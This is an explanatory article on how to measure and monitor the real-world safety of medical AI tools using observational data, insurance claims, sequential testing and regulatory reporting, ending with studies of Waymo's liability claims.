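Hospitals with more resources are more likely to use AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Other things being equal, hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely than others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 54% of major teaching hospitals were early adopters of generative AI, compared with 26% of non-teaching hospitals. Teaching hospitals may have better results because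 they have more staff, or worse results because they take the hardest cases, so it is hard to guess which way this biases a comparison between hospitals that use AI and those that don't.

Within a hospital, the clinicians who volunteer to try a new tool may be the most organised, or the ones furthest behind with their paperwork. Doctors also order many AI tests only for patients they are already worried about. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) covers 90,553 patients who had a heart CT scan at 27 English hospitals. Once the hospitals could order HeartFlow's AI blood-flow analysis, doctors used it for 14% of scanned patients, and those patients were older and had more risk factors than the study population as a whole.

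The published figures imply that the tested patients had heart attacks about 1.7 times as often as untested patients at the same hospitals, but died about a quarter less often. Neither difference measures the AI's effect, although the first makes it look dangerous and the second makes it look life-saving. Doctors chose the tested patients because their arteries looked narrowed, and the untested group may have included more people with other serious illnesses.

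### Writing down the trial first

In target trial emulation, the analyst first describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies each part of it as closely as the data allow. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain the method. For the blood-flow analysis, a plan might look like this:

| Part | Ideal trial | Copy in Medicare claims |
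|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Chest pain, and a first heart CT that shows a moderate narrowing | Codes for chest pain and a first heart CT, after a year with no heart attack, stent or blood-flow analysis |
| Strategies | AI analysis within 14 days, or care without it | A bill for the analysis within 14 days, or no bill |
| Assignment | By lot | Adjustment for recorded age, illnesses, drugs and earlier care |
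| Start of follow-up | Day of the CT | Date of service for the CT |
| Outcome | Death or heart attack within two years | Death records, and hospital stays with heart attack as the main diagnosis |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned | Compare the strategies, allowing for patients who switch |

Analysts often make mistakes in choosing when follow-up starts. Suppose an analyst assigns every patient billed for the AI analysis to the AI group and starts follow-up on the day of the CT. A patient who dies on day 5, before the hospital orders the analysis, then counts as a death without AI. Nobody in the AI group can die between the CT and the analysis, so epidemiologists call this period "immortal time". Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which this error produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparently large benefit. When the researchers designed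 the study like a trial, the ratio was 1.12, with no clear effect.

One remedy is to copy each patient into both groups on the day of the CT, when their records still fit either one. The analyst stops following the "no AI" copy if a bill for the analysis appears, and the "AI" copy if none has appeared by day 14. If a patient dies on day 5 with no bill, the death counts in both groups. Copies still being followed get extra weight if they resemble those the analyst stopped following in the same group.

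The year without an earlier analysis prevents a different error, that of including people who have already used a treatment for some time without harm. An early study of hormone therapy compared current users with non-users and found less heart disease among users, but a later trial found more. When other researchers reanalysed the early study's data, comparing women just starting the therapy with women who weren't, they also found more. A study of AI could make the same mistake by including only hospitals that still use a tool after a year, since others may have dropped it because of problems.

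Careful study design can't supply facts that are missing from billing records. The insurance claim records that the patient had a CT, but not how narrow the arteries were, which is the main reason doctors order the analysis. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

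Fairbairn's team partly avoided this problem by comparing everyone scanned before their hospital had the analysis with everyone scanned afterwards, whether or not they received it. Deaths within two years were 8% lower in the later group, but the difference disappeared after the team adjusted for age and five illnesses (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.08). Heart attacks were 18% more common in the later group after adjustment, though there was no significant difference in a second analysis of matched patients. The team, which includes a co-author at HeartFlow, calls the programme safe and doesn't mention heart attacks in the paper's abstract.

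Comparing by availability also dilutes any effect of the AI, because six in seven patients in the later group never had the analysis. The upper limit of 1.08 is compatible with about 0.25 extra deaths per 100 scanned patients. If all of those deaths occurred among patients who had the analysis, they would amount to about 1.8 per 100 of them, when 2.3 per 100 died of any cause. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the analysis changed the risk of death for those who had it.

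### How well this works for drugs

The FDA funded the RCT-DUPLICATE project to find out whether insurance claims can reproduce the results of randomised trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on 32 drug trials. For each one, the team turned the trial's rules into codes and used more than 100 characteristics to match people starting each drug. They registered the plan before comparing outcomes.

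| | All 32 trials | 16 that the team could copy closely | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and claims results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The worst mismatches often had identifiable causes. In one trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their usual treatment when they joined, which rarely happens in ordinary care. The trial found a 15% benefit, while the claims showed a 13% increase in flare-ups. But the team chose trials that seemed suitable for claims and defined "closely" only after doing the work, so 0.93 probably overstates how well the method performs in general.

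Predicting trials that are still running is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the analysis to fit a known answer. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists six such trials with results. Four of the six predictions fell within the team's margin for agreement. For one trial of a diabetes drug, the estimate from raw claims was a 46% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. After adjustment the estimate was 15%, and the trial result was 14%.

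*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 106 pairs of trials and emulations, found weaker agreement, with a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 for emulations that closely copied their trials. Emulations that used claims gave ratios 11% lower than the trials did, on average. By the review's definition, a lower ratio means fewer bad outcomes among treated patients, so this bias could hide harm in a safety study, although the review describes it as underestimating the treatment's effect. With a bias of that size, a treatment that raised the risk of harm by 10% would seem to lower it by about 2%.

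### Why AI is harder to study than a drug

RCT-DUPLICATE worked best when it compared two drugs for the same disease, because their users tend to be alike. Studies of AI usually compare it with no AI, which is closer to a trial with a placebo. In three of the diabetes trials, the new drug had almost no effect on heart disease compared with a placebo (ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00). The claims had no placebo users, so the team compared people starting the new drug with people starting an older, much cheaper one. The claims suggested that the new drugs reduced heart disease by 10%, 11% and 19%. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected some error because claims contain little information about patients' income. Hospitals that can afford AI may differ from others in a similar way.

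Pharmacy claims also list the drug and the date, whereas many AI tools generate no bill, and bills for the rest seldom show the product or version. A radiologist may learn from the AI where to look and then read other scans better without it, which makes the AI's benefit look smaller. Prescribing a drug doesn't change how the doctor treats the next patient in this way. Some AI tools also write the notes that researchers later use to count harms, which is not a problem in drug studies.

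There is little direct evidence on how much these problems matter. Only two of the 106 pairs in the 2026 review tested medical devices. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* mentions AI that reads X-rays, but only as a possible future use of the method.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Some differences between hospitals stay roughly constant, such as their location and wealth. A method called difference-in-differences removes these by comparing how much each group changed. Suppose some hospitals install an AI tool that helps emergency doctors decide whom to send home, and the analyst counts patients who return within a week:

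| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 5.0% | 5.6% | +0.6 points |
| Other hospitals | 5.2% | 5.5% | +0.3 points |
| Difference | −0.2 points | +0.1 points | +0.3 points |

Return visits rose by 0.6 points at the hospitals that adopted the tool and by 0.3 points elsewhere. The method assumes that the adopting hospitals would also have seen a 0.3-point rise without the tool, and attributes the other 0.3 points to the AI. Comparing the adopters only with their own earlier records would attribute all 0.6 points to the AI, while comparing the two groups only in the later period would attribute 0.1 points to it.

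The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, return visits would have changed by the same amount among adopters and non-adopters. This assumption fails if the adopters also closed a follow-up clinic that year, or if they bought the tool because their return visits were already climbing. Analysts can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but they can't confirm that the groups would have kept doing so without the tool. Even with 10,000 patients in each of the four cells (adopters and non-adopters, before and after adoption), the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, and shrinking it to 0.3 would take about 86,000 patients per cell.

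Many studies of AI have no comparison group. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that at a Swedish hospital, the median time from a stroke patient's brain scan to the start of clot removal fell from 47 minutes before the software was introduced to 36 while staff were learning to use it and 35 afterwards. The drop is large and quick, so the software may well have caused some of it, but it would also include the effects of anything else the hospital changed at the same time.

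### AI scribes and clinicians' time

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) used difference-in-differences to study AI scribes at five American academic health systems. The UCSF billing study had used the same method at one. The new study used the electronic record system's logs of how long clinicians spend on each task. Of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 adopted a scribe.

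Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time than they otherwise would have (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3), and had 0.49 more visits a week (0.17 to 0.81). The unadjusted averages help explain these results:

| | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of documentation per 8 scheduled hours | 2.68 | 2.57 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
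| Visits per week | 28.2 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 24.5 |

About half of the time saved comes from adopters speeding up, and half from other clinicians slowing down. Adopters' visits fell, but by less than other clinicians' did. These averages are rough because the "after" period begins when the first clinician at a site got a scribe, but both results depend heavily on assuming that, without scribes, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues.

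Most of the monthly estimates from before adoption showed no significant difference in trend. This supports the assumption, but it also implies that some estimates did show a difference. About three-quarters of the non-adopters worked at one health system, though leaving out each site in turn gave similar results. The team counted everyone with access to a scribe as an adopter, even if they rarely used it, to avoid comparing only the enthusiasts with everyone else. Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, but some of that may reflect the kind of clinician who chooses to use one often.

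ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports that the study didn't assess note quality, patient safety or clinical outcomes. An AI scribe that saved time by leaving out patients' allergies could produce the same results.

### When hospitals start at different times

Hospitals rarely adopt a tool on the same day. Staggered starts make an unrelated event less likely to coincide with adoption everywhere, but they can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose a tool prevents one return visit per 100 patients in its first six months and three per 100 after that, as staff get better at using it. Hospital A starts in January and Hospital B in July. From the first half of the year to the second, B's rate falls by one visit per 100 patients and A's falls by two. If the analyst uses A as the comparison for B, the tool appears to cause one extra return visit per 100 patients.

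The solution is to compare each new adopter only with hospitals or clinicians that haven't started yet. Rotenstein and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method designed for this problem. The results were similar, except that the repeat analysis also found less work outside normal hours. Future studies may run out of comparison hospitals. In Richwine's survey, 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from visits in 2025, and those that don't may be unusual.

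The installation date can also be the wrong starting point. In *CATalyze-AI*, a study of stroke software, every participating hospital had the software before the study began. In November 2023, specialists at the main stroke centre started to see its results for scans taken at local hospitals. A study that used installation dates would have missed this change.

### Assigning the AI by lot

A health system that can't install a tool everywhere at once could choose at random which clinics get it first. Apart from the tool, early clinics would differ from the others only by chance, and researchers could use claims to follow patients at little cost. Death would be a good outcome to measure, because claims closely matched the adjudicated deaths in the heart valve trials described earlier.

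Randomising clinics requires more patients than randomising individual patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. If 1% of the variation in outcomes is between clinics, 40 clinics of 500 patients each provide about as much information as 3,300 individually randomised patients (20,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.01)). The comparison also ends when the last clinic gets the tool, so it may miss harms that take longer to appear. Random assignment also doesn't stop a scribe from changing the codes at the clinics that have it.

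Randomised trials can also detect differences between products that a pooled study hides. Rotenstein and colleagues cite one that compared two AI scribes with a control group. Only one scribe reduced documentation time, by 9.5%.

### Outcomes the AI can't affect

When random assignment isn't possible, analysts can test for confounding with a negative control outcome. This is an outcome that the AI can't plausibly affect but that differences between the patient groups would. For example, an AI analysis of the heart's arteries shouldn't prevent hip fractures. If patients who had the analysis break fewer hips than patients who didn't, they were probably healthier to begin with.

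RCT-DUPLICATE used this check for a trial of two anti-clotting drugs. Neither drug should affect pneumonia, but patients starting the newer one had 17% fewer hospital stays for it. The project also used positive controls, which are known side effects or benefits. Of 35 control outcomes, 83% came out as expected.

However, the controls predicted poorly which emulations would match their trials. Five of the six emulations with an unexpected control result still agreed well with the trial. The emulation of a heart failure trial passed its negative control, major bleeding, but showed none of the drug's 20% benefit. A control detects only differences between patients that affect both the control outcome and the outcome being studied, so passing one is weak evidence that a comparison is fair.

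When an AI helps write records, a negative control can also detect changes in coding. Osteoarthritis develops over years, so if recorded cases rise by 15% within three months after a clinic installs an AI scribe, the scribe has probably changed what the clinic writes down. The analyst should then distrust a similar rise in recorded complications.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can look like a false alarm because someone acted on it. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 hospital patients and flags 100 of them, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses respond to the warnings and prevent 40 of those cases:

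| | Nobody acts | Nurses act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 | 18 |
| Warnings that appear correct | 60% | 20% |
| Share of cases the model appears to catch | 77% | 53% |

The warnings have halved the number of patients who deteriorate, but the model looks much less accurate in the records. A hospital that judged the model by these records might switch it off. If the developer retrained the model on them, the model might learn that the patients who most need help are at low risk.

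A prediction can also seem more accurate than it is because doctors act on it. Fairbairn and colleagues report that 33% of patients with a positive blood-flow result had a procedure to open or bypass an artery within two years, compared with 3% of those with a negative result. This difference is poor evidence that the analysis was right, since doctors use the result to decide who needs the procedure. The difference in heart attack rates, 3.1% against 0.7%, is more informative, although treatment may have prevented some heart attacks.

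A hospital can separate the accuracy of a warning from the effect of responding to it by running the model silently for a few months before showing its scores to staff. In the example, about 60% of high-scoring patients would deteriorate during the silent period and 20% afterwards, so the analyst could see that the model was accurate and that the nurses' response worked. If the model is already in use, the analyst can compare patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as sick but trigger no warning. This requires a log that keeps every score, unlike the Vietnamese hospital's log.

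## Monitoring over time and deciding when to act

A fair comparison covers only one period, and an AI product can get worse afterward if its maker updates it, a hospital changes its scanners, or doctors start using it on different patients. Post-market monitoring repeats the analysis on a schedule, under rules the analyst sets before seeing the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for post-market monitoring.

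### A plan for one heart test

Suppose an insurer wants to use its claims to monitor the AI analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. Its plan might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm to count | Death, or a hospital stay with heart attack as the main diagnosis, within 90 days of the test |
| Comparison | Patients who had the same AI test in the previous two years |
| Data delay | Three more months, so that late claims can arrive |
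| Frequency | Monthly |
| Alarm | A sequential test with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period |
| Investigation | An analyst checks the data within a week, and two cardiologists read charts within a month |
| Response | The insurer informs the maker, the hospitals and the FDA, and each hospital decides whether to suspend the test |

Comparing the product's users with its earlier users avoids some confounding, because doctors chose both groups for the test. But this comparison can only show that the product has become worse. If the product was harmful from the start, the rate won't change.

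Waiting for complete claims means a faulty update can harm more patients. For a patient tested on 31 January, the 90 days end on 1 May and the last claims arrive around 1 August. If the maker released a faulty update on 1 January and 500 patients a month have the test, about 3,500 people will have had it by August. If the update causes one extra heart attack per 100 patients, that is about 35 extra heart attacks.

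The insurer could look sooner, but incomplete claims make a product look safer than it is. If 30 patients had heart attacks and only 70% of the claims have arrived, the analyst sees 21, which looks normal if the expected number is 20. The analyst should instead compare the 21 with 14, the 70% of the expected claims that would normally have arrived by then. A usage log could show within a day that the share of positive results had jumped after an update, though not whether any patient was harmed.

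### Why repeated looks produce false alarms

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, and each repeat raises that chance. If the analyst retests all the accumulated data after every equal-sized batch, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Someone who tests every month and stops at the first significant result therefore has about a one-in-four chance of finding an "effect" within 20 months, even if the product has none.

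Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network that monitors vaccines, adopted them so they could test their data every week, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. They later developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which the FDA often uses in its safety surveillance. The agency's Sentinel system has guidance on sequential methods, including Mini-Sentinel's *Sequential Testing Working Group Report*.

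In the simplest version, the analyst knows how many cases to expect if the product has no effect. If the expected number is *μ* and the observed number *c* is larger, the test calculates:

log-likelihood ratio = *μ* − *c* + *c* · ln(*c* / *μ*)

This measures how much better the data fit the observed rate than the expected one. The alarm goes off when the result passes a limit. The analyst sets that limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is 5%. If monitoring is due to end at 20 expected cases and the analyst tests after every new case, the limit is about 3.63. With 10 expected cases, 19 observed cases give 3.20, which is below the limit, and 20 give 3.86, which sets off the alarm.

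| Expected cases so far | Cases needed for an alarm in a single planned test | Cases needed under MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |

Checking the data often requires a higher threshold for raising an alarm, but it can detect harm sooner. If a product doubles the rate of harm, the alarm will typically go off at around 10 expected cases, halfway through the planned period.

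When only one case is expected, five are enough to trigger an alarm, and a few miscoded claims could bring the count to five. Analysts can therefore require a minimum number of cases before any alarm. Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018) describes this option and recommends testing each batch of data as it arrives, whatever its size. Analysts can also decide in advance how much of the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm to use at each test, which statisticians call alpha spending.

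These methods usually assume that data already tested won't change later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". Claims data often violate it because insurers add late claims and correct old ones. An analyst who tested January's data in March may find extra January cases in June, after the March test has used part of the 5%. Waiting until the data are mostly complete reduces this problem but delays the alarm.

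### When the alarm is about the data

Sequential tests control false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by bias. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that this bias can persist even after the analyst adjusts for known confounders.

Biased records become more likely to trigger a false alarm as data accumulate. Suppose a product is harmless, but the clinics that use it record 10% more of their patients' complications than before. The observed rate settles at 1.1 times the expected rate, and the test will probably raise an alarm by the time about 900 cases are expected. Schuemie and colleagues propose combining MaxSPRT with empirical calibration, in which the analyst measures how far the results for many negative control outcomes stray from "no effect" and allows for that much error in the main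 result.

The vaccine researchers ran into this problem early on. In a trial run, they compared an older whooping-cough vaccine with its replacement, which earlier studies suggested should cause fewer seizures in children. Instead, the older vaccine appeared safer. When the team examined each site's raw data, they found that recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data.

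Monitoring many outcomes also produces false alarms. If an analyst monitors 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A plan should name a few main outcomes and set a stricter limit for the rest.

A statistically sound alarm can also reflect a change too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a margin *τ*, which clinicians choose beforehand, instead of testing for any drop. They also warn against relying on averages. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in a tenth of patients, overall accuracy falls only to 88%, and a test with a five-point margin would miss it. Their method requires knowing which predictions were right, and they acknowledge that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable.

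### How many users it takes

Before starting, the analyst should check whether the product has enough users for an alarm to be likely when harm is real. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two equal groups with risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, a single test at the 5% level needs about this many people in each:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

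Detecting a rise in risk from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes about 23,500 per group. These figures assume perfect records, and coding errors increase the number of people needed. Repeated testing also somewhat increases the study's maximum size. However, the analyst needs fewer new patients if earlier data give a precise background rate.

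Many AI products don't have that many recorded users. The count of AI services among commercially insured Americans came to 14,133 uses over six years. Even if none of them had led to a recorded harm and the records contained every harm, the rule of three explained earlier would still allow a true rate as high as 3 / 14,133, or about 1 in 4,700 uses. Only 8,272 patients accounted for these uses, so the limit per patient would be about 1 in 2,800. For the eye scan alone, with at most 3,558 uses, the data couldn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,200.

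### How updates split the sample

These calculations treat the product as the same throughout, but each update may change its risk. If an analyst needs to judge every version separately, frequent updates leave few users for each. The table assumes 24,000 users a year, spread evenly, and a comparison group as large as each version's group of users:

| Versions per year | Users per version | Highest risk still possible after no recorded harm | Smallest rise from 1% that the analyst can detect with 80% power |
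|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | To about 1.3% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | To about 1.6% |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | To about 2.1% |

Pooling the versions restores the sample size but can hide one bad release. Suppose one of four versions doubles the risk from 1% to 2% and the others are harmless. The pooled risk is then 1.25%, and a test on the year's 24,000 users has about a 74% chance of detecting the rise. Testing the bad version's 6,000 users alone has a chance of more than 99%. If all four versions shared a small fault, pooling would work better. A good plan therefore tests the versions both together and separately, and sets the limits to allow for the extra tests.

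Claims don't record the AI's version, so an analyst using only claims can run only the pooled test unless every hospital installs an update on the same day. If hospitals install it over several months, the analyst needs a log of which version each hospital was using and when to separate the groups.

Generative AI makes this harder because a product's behaviour can change when its maker edits a prompt or when another company updates the underlying model. The maker may not know about a model update, in which case a list of its own releases would show one version where there were two.

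### Reports without a denominator

The FDA's main source on harm from devices is a database of adverse event reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) started with about 950 AI devices and ended up with 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

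Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper puts the share from fewer than five devices at more than 98%, but its breakdown by product code implies at most 82%. The reports are highly concentrated either way, but that doesn't show that these products are dangerous. They may have far more users than the others, or, as Babic and colleagues suggest, their makers may report more diligently.

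Usage counts can help separate these explanations. If product A has 40 reports from 400,000 uses and product B has 10 from 5,000, A has four times as many reports, but B's rate is 20 times higher, at 20 per 10,000 uses compared with 1 for A.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for the heart test, whose product code has 101 reports. Medicare claims show that at least 15,873 patients had the test between 2018 and 2022, so there were at most about 6 reports per 1,000 patients. The true figure is lower because many other patients also had the test. The rate of reports can be very different from the rate of harm, because nobody will report that the analysis wrongly cleared a patient if the mistake is never discovered.

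The reports are often incomplete or misleading. None of the 943 gives the event's location, and 32% lack a date. Only two are classified as deaths, both in users of the blood-sugar monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In one report on the heart test, a patient with a negative result later had serious chest pain, and a second look showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow, the maker, traced the error to one of its analysts rather than its software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorts reports using standard problem codes, but one category covers both ordinary programs and AI, so the category alone doesn't show which of them failed.

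Some AI errors don't show up in any individual case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. No single healthy patient shows that the device is wrong, because even if its predictions were accurate, one in five patients would be healthy. Counting bills wouldn't reveal the error either. Someone would have to compare all the predictions with the diagnoses, which requires a log of the scores and reliable outcomes.

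Usage records can also reveal problems that nobody would think to report. If emergency doctors find a triage tool useless, they may just ignore it. A log would show them overriding its advice or no longer opening it, although a drop in use could also mean the hospital had bought a competing product.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and many alarms will be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 monitored products are harmful, and the monitoring has an 80% chance of flagging each harmful product and a 5% chance of flagging each harmless one. It will flag about 40 harmful products and 48 harmless ones, so fewer than half of the alarms will be real.

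The analyst should start with the easiest checks: whether billing codes changed, whether one hospital accounts for most of the cases, and whether the rise began with an update. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested monthly counts against background rates and ran further analyses whenever a signal crossed the threshold. For an AI product, the next step would be to read the charts and stored AI outputs for the patients who were harmed.

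Hospitals also have to decide whether to keep using the product in the meantime. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the alarm is real. If it is real, the product causes ten extra heart attacks a month. If it is false, the product prevents two. Continuing would cause an expected five heart attacks a month and prevent one, so the hospitals should suspend the product. If the first checks then show that most of the rise came from a coding change, and the chance of real harm falls to 10%, continuing would cause an expected one heart attack a month and prevent 1.8. The hospitals should then resume using the product while the chart review continues.

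Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle who has the authority to make these decisions before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The article distinguishes between overriding the AI for one patient, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart. Different people may need to make each decision. An insurer may be the first to see a pattern across hospitals, but it can't switch off the hospitals' software.

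### What regulators ask for

The FDA is still collecting ideas on how to monitor AI devices. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (FDA, 2025), a request for comment that closed that December, includes questions about what should trigger closer evaluation and how people respond when performance declines. Its examples of data sources are health records, device logs and patient-reported outcomes. Claims aren't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. In its reply, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) called for version control, audit trails, measures of clinical outcomes and set triggers for revalidation.

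The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and doesn't change policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way yet. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists three monitoring methods the FDA is considering: repeating the benchmark tests from before release, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift in performance. The FDA also raises the possibility of using AI agents to supervise the device, but notes that someone would have to evaluate those agents too.

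*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises its most important question when it asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade for devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that the paper's monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade is reasonable only if monitoring can detect the harms in question soon enough. The sample sizes above suggest that monitoring often can't detect rare harms in time, particularly in products that change every month.

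The FDA also asked who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among the candidates. Insurers could also contribute, for example by helping to monitor the tools the paper discusses that advise patients whether to seek urgent care. If a log shows that such a tool told someone to stay at home, an insurance claim could show that the person was in intensive care two days later.

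ECRI's work is at an early stage. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI. Like the FDA's reports, those reports will lack a denominator unless the hospitals also supply usage counts.

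The European Union has gone further by making monitoring a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers, meaning the companies that put these systems on the market, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the data to come from the organisations that use the system or from "other sources", a phrase broad enough to include billing data.

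Article 72's monitoring duty formally applies from 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in regulated products. But the July 2026 amendments delayed both the requirements that providers must monitor against and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The monitoring duty therefore probably has little practical force before then. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 September 2027 as the European Commission's deadline for publishing guidance on monitoring plans.

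The plans differ in how much billing data could contribute:

| Plan | Where billing data could help | Where it needs logs or clinical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA request, 2025 | Counts of users, later hospital stays and deaths | Changes in inputs and outputs, and how staff use the device |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Emergency visits after the AI's advice | Re-testing after updates, clinician review of outputs, and changes to prompts or models |
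| ECRI's work with the FDA | A denominator for problem reports, and follow-up outside the hospital | Performance in each hospital, and whether human reviewers catch errors |
| Article 72 of the EU AI Act | "Other sources" on performance after release | Accuracy, faults in particular versions, and interaction with other AI systems |

Claims are too slow for some of these duties. Under Article 73 of the EU Act, a provider generally has at most 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident to report it, or 10 days if someone has died. A claim that arrives three months later is too late to alert the provider to a single incident, but a pattern across thousands of claims could reveal a link that no hospital had noticed.

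Article 72 places the duty to monitor on the provider, but insurers or public health systems hold the bills. A provider could ask them for monthly counts of users, deaths and hospital stays without patients' names. These counts would be enough for a basic sequential test, but investigating an alarm would require someone with permission to link the bills to the logs and open individual charts.

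## Insurance claims as evidence on automated driving

Car insurance claims usually record harm, unlike medical bills, which record services. For example, someone might file a claim because a robotaxi dented their parked car. The vehicle also shows which AI system was involved, and the miles it drove are a natural denominator for claim rates. Researchers have used such claims to study both driverless taxis and cars that only assist a human driver.

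### Waymo's claims and the human benchmark

The driverless taxi company Waymo has worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, on two studies of liability claims, the claims people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Waymo (2023). Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage. Swiss Re supplied claims against privately owned cars in the same zip codes, so that the human drivers faced similar local traffic. It divided those claims by the cars' estimated annual mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. Waymo had no bodily injury claims.

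Over 3.8 million miles, these rates imply about three property damage claims, compared with about 12 for human drivers. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles.

The second study, from 2024, covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results:

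| Human benchmark | Waymo's property damage claims | Waymo's bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Newer cars with modern safety technology | 86% lower | 90% lower |

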